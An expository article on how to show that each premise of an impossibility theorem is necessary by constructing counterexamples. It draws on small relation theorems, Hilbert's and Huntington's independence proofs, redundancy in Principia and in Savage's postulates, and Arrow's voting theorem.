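# Showing That Each Premise of an Impossibility Theorem Is Necessary

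## What an impossibility theorem says and when a premise is needed

An impossibility theorem, or no-go result, is a proof that a set of conditions cannot all hold at once. In the most famous example, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates into a single collective ranking meets a short list of conditions that each seem like something a fair method should meet. Logic, physics and computer science have many such theorems. So does the study of artificial agents, where the conditions describe what an agent prefers, believes, or can prove about its own reasoning.

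To avoid the impossibility, one must give up at least one of the theorem's conditions, but the proof alone does not show which ones are worth giving up. Dropping a condition helps only if the remaining ones can all be met together, and sometimes they still conflict. To check this, one has to look for an example that meets all the conditions except the dropped one, and repeat this for each condition, which authors often don't do.

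### Two ways of stating the same theorem

A *premise* is any condition the theorem relies on, whether its author lists it or not. A *model* of a set of conditions is a case in which all of them are true. In logic, a case is a structure, which the Open Logic Project's *Semantics of First-Order Logic* defines as a domain (the objects under discussion) together with an interpretation of each symbol, such as an object for each name and a relation on the domain for each relation symbol. A set of conditions is satisfiable if it has at least one model, and an impossibility theorem proves that its conditions have none.

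Most theorems have the form "these premises imply X", whereas an impossibility theorem lists premises that cannot all be true together. The difference is one of wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* notes that premises imply X exactly when the premises together with not-X are unsatisfiable, meaning that no model makes them all true. To prove this, first suppose the premises imply X. Then X is true in every model of the premises, so no model makes the premises and not-X true together. Conversely, suppose no model makes the premises and not-X true together. Then not-X is false in every model of the premises, so X is true in every such model, which is what "imply" means.

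This argument requires only that each condition is either true or false in each case, whatever the formal language, so it also covers conditions such as "the domain is finite", which no set of first-order sentences can express. A theorem that A, B and C cannot all hold is therefore also a theorem that A and B imply not-C, and that A and C imply not-B. The author chooses which condition to negate and present as the conclusion.

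### A theorem with five conditions

A binary relation R on a set holds between some ordered pairs of its elements; "x R y" means that x bears R to y. Three properties matter here:

- R is *irreflexive* if no element bears R to itself.
- R is *transitive* if x R y and y R z together always give x R z.
- R is *serial* if every element bears R to some element.

Among the people in a room, the relation "taller than" is irreflexive and transitive. It is not serial, because the shortest person is taller than nobody. More generally, no relation on a non-empty finite set has all three properties.

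To prove it, let x₀ be any element of the set. Since R is serial, x₀ R x₁ for some x₁, then x₁ R x₂ for some x₂, and so on without end. The set is finite, so the sequence must repeat an element, which means xᵢ = xⱼ for some i < j. By transitivity, xᵢ R xⱼ. Since xⱼ = xᵢ, it follows that xᵢ R xᵢ, so R is not irreflexive.

The theorem has five conditions, counting "finite" and "non-empty". For each of them there is an example that meets the other four.

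| Condition dropped | Example | Where the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | "Less than" on the natural numbers | The numbers never run out |
| Non-empty | The empty set, with the empty relation | There are no elements |
| Irreflexive | One point that bears R to itself | The point itself |
| Transitive | Three points with a R b, b R c, c R a and nothing else | a R b and b R c, but not a R c |
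| Serial | "Less than" on the numbers 1 and 2 | 2 is less than neither |

The University of Washington's *Properties of Relations and Infinite Domains*, a logic handout by S. Marc Cohen, includes the example of "less than" on an infinite set of numbers. It also has examples similar to two others used here. Identity is transitive and serial but not irreflexive, and "smaller than" among blocks of a few fixed sizes is transitive and irreflexive but not serial. The empty set and the three-point cycle are new here. All three properties hold on the empty set because each is a claim about every element, and there are no elements to violate it. In the cycle, no point bears R to itself and each point bears R to the next, so the relation is irreflexive and serial on a finite, non-empty set.

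Each of the five examples is a *witness*, meaning that it satisfies every premise but one and the theorem's conclusion fails for it. An impossibility theorem concludes that its conditions cannot all hold together, so a witness is a case in which all but one of them do. A premise is *redundant* if the theorem stays true without it, and *necessary* otherwise. A witness proves that the premise it violates is necessary. Because all five conditions have witnesses, they form a *minimal inconsistent set*, which means that they cannot all hold together, but any four of them can.

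The theorem can be stated as an implication: a relation on a non-empty finite set that is irreflexive and transitive is not serial. The pair of numbers 1 and 2 also shows that the implication's four premises can be true together. This is worth knowing because premises that no case satisfies imply every sentence.

Redundant premises are easy to overlook because adding premises to a valid argument never makes it invalid. Someone who checks a proof line by line can therefore approve a theorem that has more premises than it needs. Some authors keep a redundant axiom on purpose; *More on the Axioms of Plane Geometry* explains that this saves having to prove the statement. Suppose the list above also contained *asymmetry*, the condition that x R y rules out y R x. The theorem would still be true. But irreflexivity and transitivity already imply asymmetry, since x R y and y R x would give x R x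 by transitivity, which irreflexivity forbids. So asymmetry is redundant, and giving it up alone would not avoid the impossibility.

Irreflexivity is also redundant on the six-item list, because an asymmetric relation cannot relate anything to itself. We can delete either condition but not both, because the single point that bears R to itself meets all the others. The list therefore contains two minimal inconsistent sets, one with irreflexivity and one with asymmetry. The three-point cycle is also asymmetric, so it shows that transitivity is necessary in both sets.

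Mathematicians have long asked the same question about axioms. *An independent axiom system for the real numbers* (2021) defines an axiom system as independent if no axiom follows from the rest. The classical method of proving this, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Independence of an axiom system*, is to construct a case in which one axiom is false and all the others are true. David Hilbert used this method on his axioms for geometry.

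### "Finite" and "non-empty"

A reader asked to list the conditions of the little theorem would probably name only irreflexivity, transitivity and seriality. They would miss non-emptiness and finiteness, because the phrase "on a non-empty finite set" reads like a description of the setting. A *framework assumption* is a premise like these two, built into the setting or the definitions and absent from the numbered list.

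Such assumptions sometimes go unstated in practice. Computer scientists teach a close relative of the theorem about directed graphs, which are points joined by arrows. A directed acyclic graph, or DAG, is one in which no route along the arrows returns to its starting point, and a sink is a point with no outgoing arrow. The University of Illinois lecture slides *Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2020) state that every DAG has at least one source and at least one sink, without specifying that the graph is finite or non-empty. The proof uses both assumptions when it begins by taking a longest path, since an infinite graph may have no longest path and an empty graph has no path at all. The omission is harmless in an algorithms course, where everybody takes graphs to be finite. Notes from the same university by Har-Peled (2024), *DAGs, sinks, extraction order, and dynamic programming*, restrict the lemma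 to graphs with n ≥ 1 vertices, and the proof explicitly uses the graph's finiteness.

The premise that a domain is non-empty can also be hidden in a background definition. Cohen argues in a handout that any irreflexive, transitive and serial relation must have an infinite domain. The argument starts from a domain with one object and shows that it needs a second, then a third, and so on. The argument doesn't cover the empty domain, and within first-order logic it doesn't have to, because the standard definition of a structure requires a non-empty domain. The Open Logic Project points out that this requirement affects which sentences count as logical truths. It also affects Cohen's theorem, which would be false if the definition allowed empty domains.

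### Four things that "the theorem needs this premise" can mean

People mean different things when they say a theorem needs a premise, and the differences show up even in an example this small.

They may mean that the proof uses the premise, which is a fact about one proof. On the six-item list, for example, a proof could end by observing that x R x contradicts asymmetry, and so use asymmetry even though it is redundant. But if some correct proof never uses a premise, the theorem holds without it. Checking where a proof uses each premise is therefore an easy way to catch some redundant ones, but it cannot show that a premise is necessary. The mathematician Paul Halmos asked the two questions separately in his advice to readers, which *A journey into Mathematics* reproduces: "Is the hypothesis necessary?" and, some lines later, "Where does the proof use the hypothesis?"

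They may mean that the theorem fails without the premise, which is necessity in the sense defined above. Showing this requires a witness, which establishes that no correct proof of the theorem can omit the premise.

Saying that a premise cannot be weakened is a stronger claim than saying it is necessary. Irreflexivity and transitivity are both necessary, yet the pair can be replaced with something weaker. A cycle is a chain of elements, each bearing R to the next, that ends where it began; an element that bears R to itself counts as a cycle of length one. An irreflexive and transitive relation has no cycles, because transitivity would shrink any cycle to an element that bears R to itself. The converse is false. On three points, the relation with only 1 R 2 and 2 R 3 has no cycles, but it is not transitive because 1 R 3 is missing. "No cycles" is therefore strictly weaker than the pair, and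 the theorem still holds with it: no relation on a non-empty finite set is both serial and free of cycles, which is the sink half of Har-Peled's lemma. The old proof still works and is shorter, because the sequence completes a cycle as soon as it returns to an earlier element. This weaker premise could be guessed from the witnesses, since the lone point and the three-point ring are both cycles.

A premise is *tight* relative to a stated weaker condition if the theorem fails when that condition replaces the premise. For example, suppose we keep irreflexivity but replace transitivity with asymmetry. The three-point cycle is irreflexive, asymmetric and serial, so the theorem fails, and transitivity is tight relative to asymmetry. Transitivity is not tight relative to the condition "no cycles", because the theorem still holds with that replacement.

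The finiteness premise can also be weakened. The set only needs to have some element from which steps along R lead to finitely many elements. If the sequence in the proof starts there, it stays within a finite collection, so it must repeat, and the proof still works. This weakening, like the asymmetry example, is new here. Unlike the original theorem, the weakened one covers "greater than" on the natural numbers, since the steps from 5 lead only to 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

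The same case refutes the strongest reading, that the premises describe exactly the cases where the conclusion holds. Zero is not greater than any natural number, so "greater than" is not serial, and the conclusion holds on an infinite set. Finiteness is therefore not a necessary condition for the conclusion, though it is a necessary premise of the theorem, because without it the theorem has a counterexample.

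Whether a list of premises is exact also depends on what the list describes. "Finite and non-empty" is an exact description, or nearly, of the *sets* that admit no irreflexive, transitive and serial relation. The empty set admits one. For an infinite set, we can construct one by choosing an endless sequence of distinct elements, then defining R so that each element of the sequence bears R to all the later ones and everything outside the sequence bears R to everything in it. But McCallum (2007), in *Can this problem be done in ZF?*, raised a textbook exercise of this kind and observed that the solution seems to require the countable axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that permits an infinite series of arbitrary selections. The claim of exactness therefore also depends on a framework assumption.

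For relations, strengthening the theorem's conclusion makes the absence of cycles necessary as well as sufficient. A relation R has no cycles if and only if every non-empty finite subset contains an element that bears R to nothing in that subset. The forward direction follows from applying the theorem to each subset. Conversely, if R has a cycle, the cycle's members form a finite subset in which every element bears R to another member or to itself. Economists know this result as a fact about choice, which *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations* (2022) states as a lemma: every non-empty finite set of options has a maximal element, one to which the agent strictly prefers nothing else in the set, exactly when the preferences are acyclic. Economic models usually assume transitive preferences, which is more than this result requires.

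A theorem that assumes transitive preferences when acyclic ones would be enough covers fewer agents than it could, and a designer who gives up transitivity to escape it may find that a version assuming only acyclicity still applies. Published theorems about agents have more conditions than this one, and their framework assumptions are harder to spot than "finite". For which of them has anyone produced a witness for each condition?

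## Proving axioms independent: the practice and its history

The habit of producing a witness for each condition comes from geometry. Euclid's parallel postulate, in its usual modern form, states that through a point not on a given line there is exactly one line, in the same plane, that never meets the given one. Mathematicians tried for about two thousand years to derive it from Euclid's other axioms. They settled the question by *reinterpretation*, which means giving the words of an axiom system new meanings that make one axiom false and the others true. A proof that doesn't depend on what the words mean is still valid under the new meanings, so if it starts from true axioms, its conclusion must be true. The false axiom therefore can't be proved from the others.

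### A geometry with many parallels

In 1868, Eugenio Beltrami published one of the early models, which Blanchette (2017) describes in *Models in Geometry and Logic*. In this model, "point" means a point strictly inside a circle of radius 1, and "line" means a chord of that circle without its endpoints. "Between" and "lies on" keep their usual meanings. Two points still determine exactly one line, and a line that enters a triangle through one side still leaves it through another.

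The parallel postulate fails, as an example added here shows. Let the given line be the horizontal diameter and the given point be (0, ½). A line of slope m through that point crosses the horizontal axis at x = −1/(2m), which is inside the circle only if m is above ½ or below −½. Infinitely many chords through the point, those with slopes from −½ to ½, therefore miss the diameter.

Lengths have to change too, because one of the axioms requires that there always be room to mark off a long segment, and with ordinary lengths there would be none near the rim. So we give a point at ordinary distance r from the centre the new distance ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which grows without limit as r approaches 1. The points at 0, 1/2, 4/5 and 13/14 along a radius are then equally spaced, and one can keep going forever without reaching the rim. Hilbert (1902), in *The Foundations of Geometry*, used the three-dimensional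 version, the inside of a sphere. He counted two figures as congruent when a transformation that keeps lines straight and maps the sphere to itself carries one onto the other. All his axioms then hold except the one about parallels.

### Hilbert's proof for the triangle axiom

David Hilbert's *Foundations of Geometry*, first published in German in 1899, has twenty axioms in five groups, and he wanted to know whether each one follows from the others. Axiom IV,6 concerns triangles. Its main consequence is the side-angle-side theorem: if two sides and the angle between them in one triangle match those in another, the third sides match too. Hilbert proved IV,6 independent in four steps.

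1. He kept the ordinary meanings of "point", "line", "plane", "between" and "equal angles". Every axiom that mentions only these is still true.
2. He changed the length of a segment. If its endpoints differ by Δx, Δy and Δz in their coordinates, its new length is √((Δx + Δy)² + Δy² + Δz²).
3. He checked the axioms about segments. Along any single line, the new length is the ordinary length times a constant that depends only on the line's direction. One can therefore still mark off any length on any ray in exactly one way, and the lengths of adjacent segments still add up.
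4. He found two triangles that violate the theorem. Let O = (0, 0), A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (½, ½), all in the plane z = 0. Triangles OAC and OBC both have a right angle at C and share the side OC, and AC and BC both have length ½. But OA has length 1, while OB has length √2.

The side-angle-side theorem follows from IV,6 together with the other axioms. Since the others hold here and the theorem doesn't, IV,6 must fail.

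### What the method presupposes, and Frege's objection

Hilbert built his non-Euclidean geometry out of ordinary geometry, and ordinary geometry out of pairs of numbers. If the arithmetic of those numbers were contradictory, his models would prove nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* explains that all the consistency proofs in the book are relative in this way. The independence proofs are too, since they show that the parallel postulate is independent of the other axioms provided that the background theory is consistent. This condition matters more for infinite models, which need a theory of infinitely many things, than for small finite ones like the previous section's three-point cycle, which anyone can check by inspection.

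The logician Gottlob Frege had a deeper objection. In letters to Hilbert from December 1899, and later in print, he argued that an axiom is the thought its words express, not the words themselves, and that thoughts about points and lines have a fixed subject. On his view, if someone lets "point" mean a pair of numbers, the same words express different thoughts, and the independence of those thoughts doesn't show that the original ones are independent. Blanchette finds a similar attitude in Johann Heinrich Lambert in the eighteenth century. Lambert knew that one alternative to the parallel postulate holds for triangles on a sphere, but arcs on a sphere are not straight lines, and he kept trying to prove the postulate.

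The encyclopedia illustrates the worry with the sentences "Jones had a nightmare" and "Jones didn't have a dream". If "Jones" means the number 7, "had a nightmare" means "is prime" and "had a dream" means "is greater than 12", then both sentences are true, so they are consistent by Hilbert's method. But in their ordinary meanings they contradict each other, because a nightmare is a kind of dream.

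Hilbert replied that a theory is only a scaffolding of concepts and their relations, and that the basic elements can be anything that fits. He had a precedent in projective geometry, where exchanging the words "point" and "line" turns every theorem about the plane into another theorem. Eder and Schiemer, in *Hilbert, Duality, and the Geometrical Roots of Model Theory*, trace his method partly to this principle of duality, which he mentioned in the same letter. His reply also suggests that if the argument about Jones relies on nightmares being dreams, then "every nightmare is a dream" is a premise and belongs on the list. The model with the number 7 then violates that premise, because 7 is a prime that is not greater than 12.

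Some scholars think Frege misunderstood what Hilbert had proved. Others, Blanchette among them, think Frege was asking a different question, about what follows once the concepts involved are fully analysed. On either reading, Hilbert proved his claim that the axiom cannot be deduced from the others by steps that ignore the meanings of the geometric words. Frege sketched a very similar method in 1906, but he never developed it, and in 1910 he still held that nobody could prove the parallel axiom unprovable.

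### Huntington and complete independence

In the United States, a group now known as the postulate theorists made independence proofs a standard part of presenting an axiom system. Its members included E. H. Moore, Oswald Veblen and, above all, Edward V. Huntington. In *A set of postulates for abstract geometry* (1913), Huntington rebuilt Euclidean geometry from a class of "spheres" and the single relation "inside". He regarded the postulates as neither true nor false until someone assigns a meaning to those two terms, and he proved independence with what he called pseudo-geometries. For example, one of the postulates is false when the "spheres" are the numbers 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 14, 15, 21 and 210, and "inside" means "is a factor of".

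Huntington had eighteen general laws, which describe how things relate if they exist, and seven existence postulates. He showed that the general laws are independent of each other, and that each existence postulate is independent of all the other postulates. He did not show that the general laws are independent of the existence postulates. He wrote that slight changes of wording would have secured this, but would have been needlessly artificial. He also thought independence less important than showing that the postulates describe just one type of structure.

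Moore had asked for *complete independence*, which requires a model for every combination of true and false axioms. For n axioms that means 2ⁿ models, whereas ordinary independence needs only n. In 1924 Huntington proved the complete independence of five axioms about betweenness on a line, using 32 models. Alama (2013), in *Sharpening independence results for Huntington's affine geometry*, rechecked the result with automated provers. All of Huntington's models had four points, and Alama found that eleven of them could be smaller. An older list of axioms for betweenness had twelve postulates and so required 4,096 models, which W. E. van der Walle dealt with in 1924 as well.

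### Redundancies that went unnoticed

Hilbert wrote that none of his axioms follows from the rest. He printed no models for the axioms of order, saying only that the proofs within each group are easy and referring readers to his lectures. One of those axioms, II,4, states in effect that any four points on a line can be put in order. Moore showed in 1902 that it is redundant, and Huntington notes that Hilbert omitted it from the third German edition, of 1909. The 1902 English translation still contains Hilbert's claim of independence, with a translator's footnote citing Moore's paper.

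The derivation relies on axiom II,5, which Moritz Pasch introduced. Under this axiom, a line that crosses one side of a triangle without passing through a corner also crosses another side. Suppose that B lies between A and C, and C lies between B and D. We want to show that C lies between A and D.

- Choose a point E off the line, and a point F such that E lies between C and F. By Pasch's axiom the segments AE and BF cross, at a point G.
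- The line CF crosses side BD of triangle BGD at C. It meets the line BG only at F, which lies beyond G, so it must cross side GD.
- The line CF has now crossed side GD of triangle AGD. It meets the line AG only at E, which lies beyond G, so it must cross side AD. It can do that only at C.

Similar arguments cover the other arrangements. Axiom II,4 is about points on a single line, but the proof has to use points off that line, which may be why Hilbert missed it.

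*Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic, also has a redundant axiom. Its first volume (1910) contains five axioms for "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), where p → q abbreviates ¬p ∨ q. Paul Bernays examined them in a 1918 thesis, part of which he published in 1926. Ordinary truth tables can't show that any of the axioms is independent, because all five are true in every row, so Bernays used tables with more than two values.

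The following table of that kind has been checked step by step but is not quoted from him. The values are 0 (true), 1 (false) and 2. The value of p ∨ q is the product of the two values, except that 2 × 2 counts as 0. Negation swaps 0 and 1 and leaves 2 unchanged, so ¬x ∨ x, and therefore x → x, always has the value 0.

| Axiom | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taut | (p ∨ p) → p | At p = 2 the value is 2, so the axiom fails |
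| Add | q → (p ∨ q) | Always 0, because the product contains both ¬q and q |
| Perm | (p ∨ q) → (q ∨ p) | Always 0, because the order of factors is irrelevant |
| Assoc | (p ∨ (q ∨ r)) → (q ∨ (p ∨ r)) | Always 0, for the same reason |
| Sum | (q → r) → ((p ∨ q) → (p ∨ r)) | Always 0 |

Only Sum takes some work. If p = 0, the product contains a 0. If p = 1, the formula reduces to x → x. If p = 2, the last part, p ∨ r, is 0 unless r = 1. When r = 1, the whole formula is the product of q, ¬(2 × q) and 2, which is 0 for every value of q.

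The rule of inference preserves the value 0, since 0 → q has the same value as q. Everything derivable from the other four axioms therefore has the value 0 under every assignment. Taut does not always have the value 0, so it is independent of them.

Assoc is the redundant axiom. Let Z be its right-hand side, q ∨ (p ∨ r). Add and Perm give p → Z. Add also gives r → (p ∨ r), so Sum gives (q ∨ r) → Z. Sum and Perm then lead from p ∨ (q ∨ r) to p ∨ Z, to Z ∨ p and to Z ∨ Z, and Taut gives Z. (Sum, with ¬p in place of p, lets us chain the implications.) Bernays also proved that the remaining four axioms are independent.

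Pieri published a set of eleven postulates for the geometry of lines in 1901. According to *A Set of Axioms for Line Geometry*, Hedrick and Ingold showed in 1914 that the postulates were not independent and replaced them with a set of five.

One of the postulates in Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice is redundant, which went unnoticed for more than sixty years. In 1954 Savage listed seven postulates about an agent's preferences between *acts*, where an act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. An agent satisfies all seven exactly when it maximises expected utility, for some probabilities and some bounded scale of utility. The third postulate, P3, applies to every event in which the agent cares what happens, called a *non-null* event. It requires the agent to prefer consequence x to consequence y given such an event exactly when it prefers x to y outright. In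 *Savage's P3 is Redundant*, Hartmann (2020) proved that P3 follows from the other six postulates.

The following outline is a reconstruction made here. It uses four postulates:

- P1: the agent ranks all acts completely and transitively.
- P2: if two acts agree outside an event, it makes no difference what they agree on there.
- P4: which of two events the agent would rather stake a prize on does not depend on the prize.
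- P7: if, given some event, an act is at least as good as each consequence of a second act, it is at least as good as the second act. The same holds with "at most as good".

Suppose the agent finds x at least as good as y, but strictly prefers y to x given event A. Let g be the act that yields y if A happens and x otherwise. By P2 the agent strictly prefers g to getting x for certain. But x is at least as good as both consequences of g, so by P7 x is at least as good as g, which is a contradiction. Conditioning on an event therefore never reverses the agent's preference between x and y.

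The agent could still strictly prefer x to y but be indifferent between them given A. In that case, an act that yields x if A occurs and y otherwise is worth no more to the agent than y for certain. By P4 the same is true of every other pair of consequences, so the agent is indifferent between all consequences given A. By P7 it is then indifferent between all acts given A, which makes A null. P3 therefore holds for every event that isn't null.

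P5 and P6 play no part in this. Frahm and Hartmann's *Erratum to "Savage's P3 is Redundant"* (2023), which corrects Hartmann's earlier statement of those two postulates, also notes that the theorem doesn't depend on them.

Harju, Liesiö and Virtanen (2023), in *Independent postulates for subjective expected utility*, then gave an example for each of the other six postulates that violates only that postulate. An agent that judges acts solely by what they yield in one particular state violates only P6. Their example for P4 lets the value of one consequence depend on whether the state has an odd or an even number. As far as they knew, nobody had verified the independence of the postulates before. They quote a 2017 paper whose author assumed that someone had: "Presumably, Savage and others have checked".

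They also attribute P3's redundancy to P7, which Savage added to cover the case of infinitely many consequences. If there are only finitely many, the first six postulates are enough, and P3 is independent of the other five. Courses usually teach this finite version, which omits P7. Adding a premise to a list can thus make another redundant, even if every premise on the original list was necessary.

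### Independent axioms and necessary premises

Each of these axiom systems has a model in which all the axioms are true, but no case satisfies all the conditions of an impossibility theorem. To prove the parallel postulate independent, one must find a geometry that satisfies the other axioms and also check that the postulate fails there, since Euclid's own geometry satisfies the other axioms too. For an impossibility theorem, it is enough to find a case that satisfies all the conditions but one, because the theorem implies that the remaining condition fails.

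Euclid's other axioms neither prove nor refute the parallel postulate, so a geometer can consistently add either the postulate or its negation. If one condition is removed from a minimal inconsistent set, however, the remaining conditions refute it.

The conditions of an impossibility theorem are never completely independent, because no model satisfies all of them. The five conditions of the previous section's theorem allow 32 combinations of true and false, and by this report's count exactly 16 have models. One of the conditions is that the set is non-empty. When it holds, the other four conditions allow 16 combinations, and all of these have models except the one the theorem rules out, which leaves 15. The empty set adds only one more, because it meets all four of the other conditions.

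An axiom can be independent of the others and still be unnecessary for a particular theorem, so proving that axioms are independent doesn't settle which of them the theorem needs. One of Huntington's five axioms, which he called "detached", states that if one point is between two others, all three are distinct. It doesn't follow from the other four, but he never needed it to derive the older postulates from his new list.

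By contrast, an axiom that is redundant in a set of axioms is also redundant in every theorem that assumes the whole set. If someone proved that no agent can satisfy all seven of Savage's postulates and some further condition, rejecting P3 alone would not avoid the result, just as giving up asymmetry alone did not avoid the impossibility in the previous section.

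## What a counterexample to a dropped premise does not show

A witness proves that the theorem fails without a given premise. It does not show that giving up the premise is a good way to avoid the impossibility, and having a witness for every numbered condition does not show that an author has found all the premises. Arrow's theorem about voting illustrates both points.

The theorem is that, with three or more options and ties allowed in every ranking, no rule for combining the voters' rankings meets all five conditions below. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists the conditions in this form. The last column gives a witness for each condition, for three voters choosing among A, B and C.

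| Condition | Requirement | A rule that meets the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted Domain | The rule handles every combination of individual rankings | Majority vote on each pair, where voters may not submit ties or put B last |
| Social Ordering | The group's ranking is complete and transitive | Majority vote on each pair, with no restriction |
| Weak Pareto | If every voter strictly prefers x to y, so does the group | The group is always indifferent |
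| Non-Dictatorship | There is no voter whose strict preferences the group always shares | The group copies voter 1 |
| Independence | The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each voter ranks x and y | Each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, and the totals decide |

Most of these rules are textbook examples, but this report adds the always indifferent group and the following checks. Without a restriction, majority voting can produce a cycle. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB give majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A. The ban on putting B last prevents this. If one majority preferred C to A and another preferred A to B, at least one of the three voters would belong to both and have the ranking CAB, which puts B last. The opposite cycle would need a voter with the ranking ACB, which also puts B last.

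The points rule violates Independence. If two voters have the ranking ABC and the third has BCA, then A and B tie with four points each. If the third voter switches to BAC, A wins by five points to four, although no voter has changed which of A and B they prefer.

### Vetoes in place of dictators

All five conditions are necessary, but Unrestricted Domain is stronger than the theorem needs. With three voters and three options, it covers 2,197 combinations of rankings, and the number grows quickly with more options. Arrow already knew that a weaker condition is enough. One such condition, the free triple property, requires only that for any three options, every combination of rankings of those three can occur. A group with many options therefore can't avoid the impossibility by excluding some combinations if the free triple property still holds.

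Social Ordering is tight relative to at least one weaker condition, but that is little help. The weaker condition requires the group's strict preferences to be transitive, but not its ties. Amartya Sen showed in 1969 that this is compatible with the other four conditions. For example, the group could strictly prefer x to y when every voter does, and otherwise treat them as tied. If one voter ranks the options ACB and another ranks them BAC, then A ties with B and B ties with C, yet the group prefers A to C.

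Under this rule any voter can block any group preference. Allan Gibbard proved that every rule of this kind has a set of voters, the oligarchs, whose unanimous strict preferences the group adopts. Each oligarch can also veto a group preference that goes against their own. If there is only one oligarch, that voter is a dictator. So if we strengthen Non-Dictatorship to "nobody has a veto", the impossibility returns, even though the group's ties need not be transitive.

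The same thing happens when completeness is dropped. Pini, Rossi and colleagues, in *Aggregating partially ordered preferences*, discuss the Pareto rule, which ranks x above y if all voters do and otherwise treats them as incomparable. This is the rule from the last example with "incomparable" in place of "tied", and every voter still has a veto.

A short argument, original to this report, shows that some voter always has a veto. If a rule meets the other four conditions and yields transitive but possibly incomplete group rankings, we can relabel every incomparable pair as a tie. This makes the rankings complete without changing their strict preferences, so those preferences are still transitive, and the other four conditions still hold. Gibbard's theorem then applies. The argument assumes that each voter's own ranking is complete. Pini and colleagues also allow voters' rankings to be incomplete,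 and they prove that some voter still has a veto if the group's top options all tie with one another, or its bottom options do.

Incomparability also raises the question of what a dictator is. Pini and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- The group's ranking is always identical to a *strong dictator's*.
- The group shares every strict preference of a *dictator*.
- If a *weak dictator* prefers x to y, the group either agrees or finds them incomparable.

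The second and third definitions coincide on complete rankings, so Arrow didn't need to choose between them. Under the Pareto rule, nobody is a dictator but everybody is a weak dictator. The rule therefore shows that completeness is necessary if Non-Dictatorship bans only dictators, but not if it also bans weak dictators. When dropping one premise makes another ambiguous, we have to restate the ambiguous premise before we can test whether the dropped one is necessary, and the wording we choose can determine the result.

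### Joining and splitting premises

Whether a premise is necessary also depends on how the author divides up the premises. To use an example made up for this report, no even square is prime, because no square is prime. If "n is an even square" counts as one premise, it is necessary, because without it n could be 3. If we split it into "n is even" and "n is a square", the first is redundant, but the second is still necessary because without it n could be 2.

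We can now replace "n is a square" with "if n is even, then n is a square". Together with "n is even", this is equivalent to the original premises, but now both premises are necessary. Without "n is even", n could be 3, which satisfies the conditional because it isn't even. Without the conditional, n could be 2. Evenness still has nothing to do with why the theorem is true, even though dropping it now allows a counterexample. Huntington declined to make all his postulates independent by rewording them, and examples like this suggest that he lost little.

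The result of splitting a premise can also depend on the other premises in the list. Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences*, follow Sen in dividing transitivity into four parts: one for two strict preferences in a row, one for two ties, and two for a strict preference and a tie in either order. If preferences are complete, the mixed parts follow from the other two. Suppose x is better than y, and y ties with z. If x were not better than z, then by completeness z would either tie with x or be better than x. In the first case x would tie with y, and in the second z would be better than y, and both contradict the supposition. Without completeness, none of the four parts follows from the other three. Deleting completeness from a list may therefore turn redundant premises into necessary ones.

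### Infinitely many voters

The table of witnesses for Arrow's theorem covers only the conditions on the numbered list. Arrow's list didn't include Social Ordering, because he built it into his definition of a social welfare function. Later authors made it a separate condition, which lets them ask what happens without it. The assumption that there are finitely many voters usually remains part of the setting, but the theorem needs it too. In 1970 Peter Fishburn proved that with infinitely many voters, some rule meets all five conditions.

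To see how, call certain coalitions of voters "large". The group prefers x to y when the voters who do so form a large coalition, and if neither side is large, x and y tie. This works if the large coalitions satisfy five requirements:

- The whole electorate is large.
- Any coalition that contains a large one is large.
- The overlap of two large coalitions is large.
- Of any coalition and the voters outside it, exactly one is large.
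- No single voter is large.

Weak Pareto follows from the first requirement, and Independence is immediate. For transitivity, suppose one large coalition prefers x to y and another prefers y to z. The voters who belong to both coalitions prefer x to z, and they also form a large coalition. There is no dictator, since any one person can be outvoted by everyone else together.

With finitely many voters, no rule can satisfy all five requirements. If we split a large coalition in two, one of the parts must be large, and if we keep splitting we end up with a single voter. With infinitely many voters this need not happen. We can start by counting a coalition as large if it leaves out only finitely many people. But the rule must also decide whether the odd-numbered or the even-numbered voters count as large, and settle every other split of this kind. Eastaugh (2023), in *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters,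 and reverse mathematics*, explains that Fishburn's theorem is equivalent to the claim that such a set of decisions exists for every infinite electorate. The usual axioms of set theory can't prove that claim without the axiom of choice or something like it, so the counterexample used to show that finiteness is necessary depends on an additional assumption.

In *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators*, Mihara gives a more concrete example, but computing its results requires an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can.

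Allowing an infinite electorate also avoids the impossibility only in a limited sense. *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators* (Kirman and Sondermann, 1972) shows that under any rule that satisfies the other conditions, the coalitions that can impose their strict preferences on the group meet the first four requirements. If we divide an infinite electorate into a million blocs, one bloc can therefore impose its strict preferences on everyone else.

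Other details of the setting are redundant. Eastaugh states Arrow's theorem for a non-empty, finite set of voters, and Pini and colleagues state it for at least two. By a check made for this report, neither minimum is needed. With one voter, Weak Pareto makes that voter a dictator. With none, every preference counts as unanimous, so the group would have to prefer x to y and also y to x, which is impossible. No one can test a framework assumption, such as the size of an electorate or the number of queries a verifier may make, until someone notices it.

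### Continuity and completeness

Economists often treat continuity as a technical convenience. Schmeidler (1971), in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*, proved that it can bring a substantive assumption with it. His theorem has five premises:

- *Connectedness.* The options form a space without gaps, such as all possible quantities of bread and wine. Formally, the only sets of options that are both open and closed are the empty set and the whole space.
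- *Transitivity.* Preferences are transitive.
- *Non-triviality.* The agent strictly prefers some option to another.
- *Closedness.* If options at least as good as x get closer and closer to some option, that option is also at least as good as x. The same holds with "at most as good".
- *Openness.* If y is better than x, so is every option close enough to y. The same holds with "worse".

The conclusion is that the agent's preferences are complete. *A bi-preference interplay between transitivity and completeness* (Giarlotta and Watson, 2020) separates the ordering and topological parts of Schmeidler's proof. The following sketch uses two of the properties identified there.

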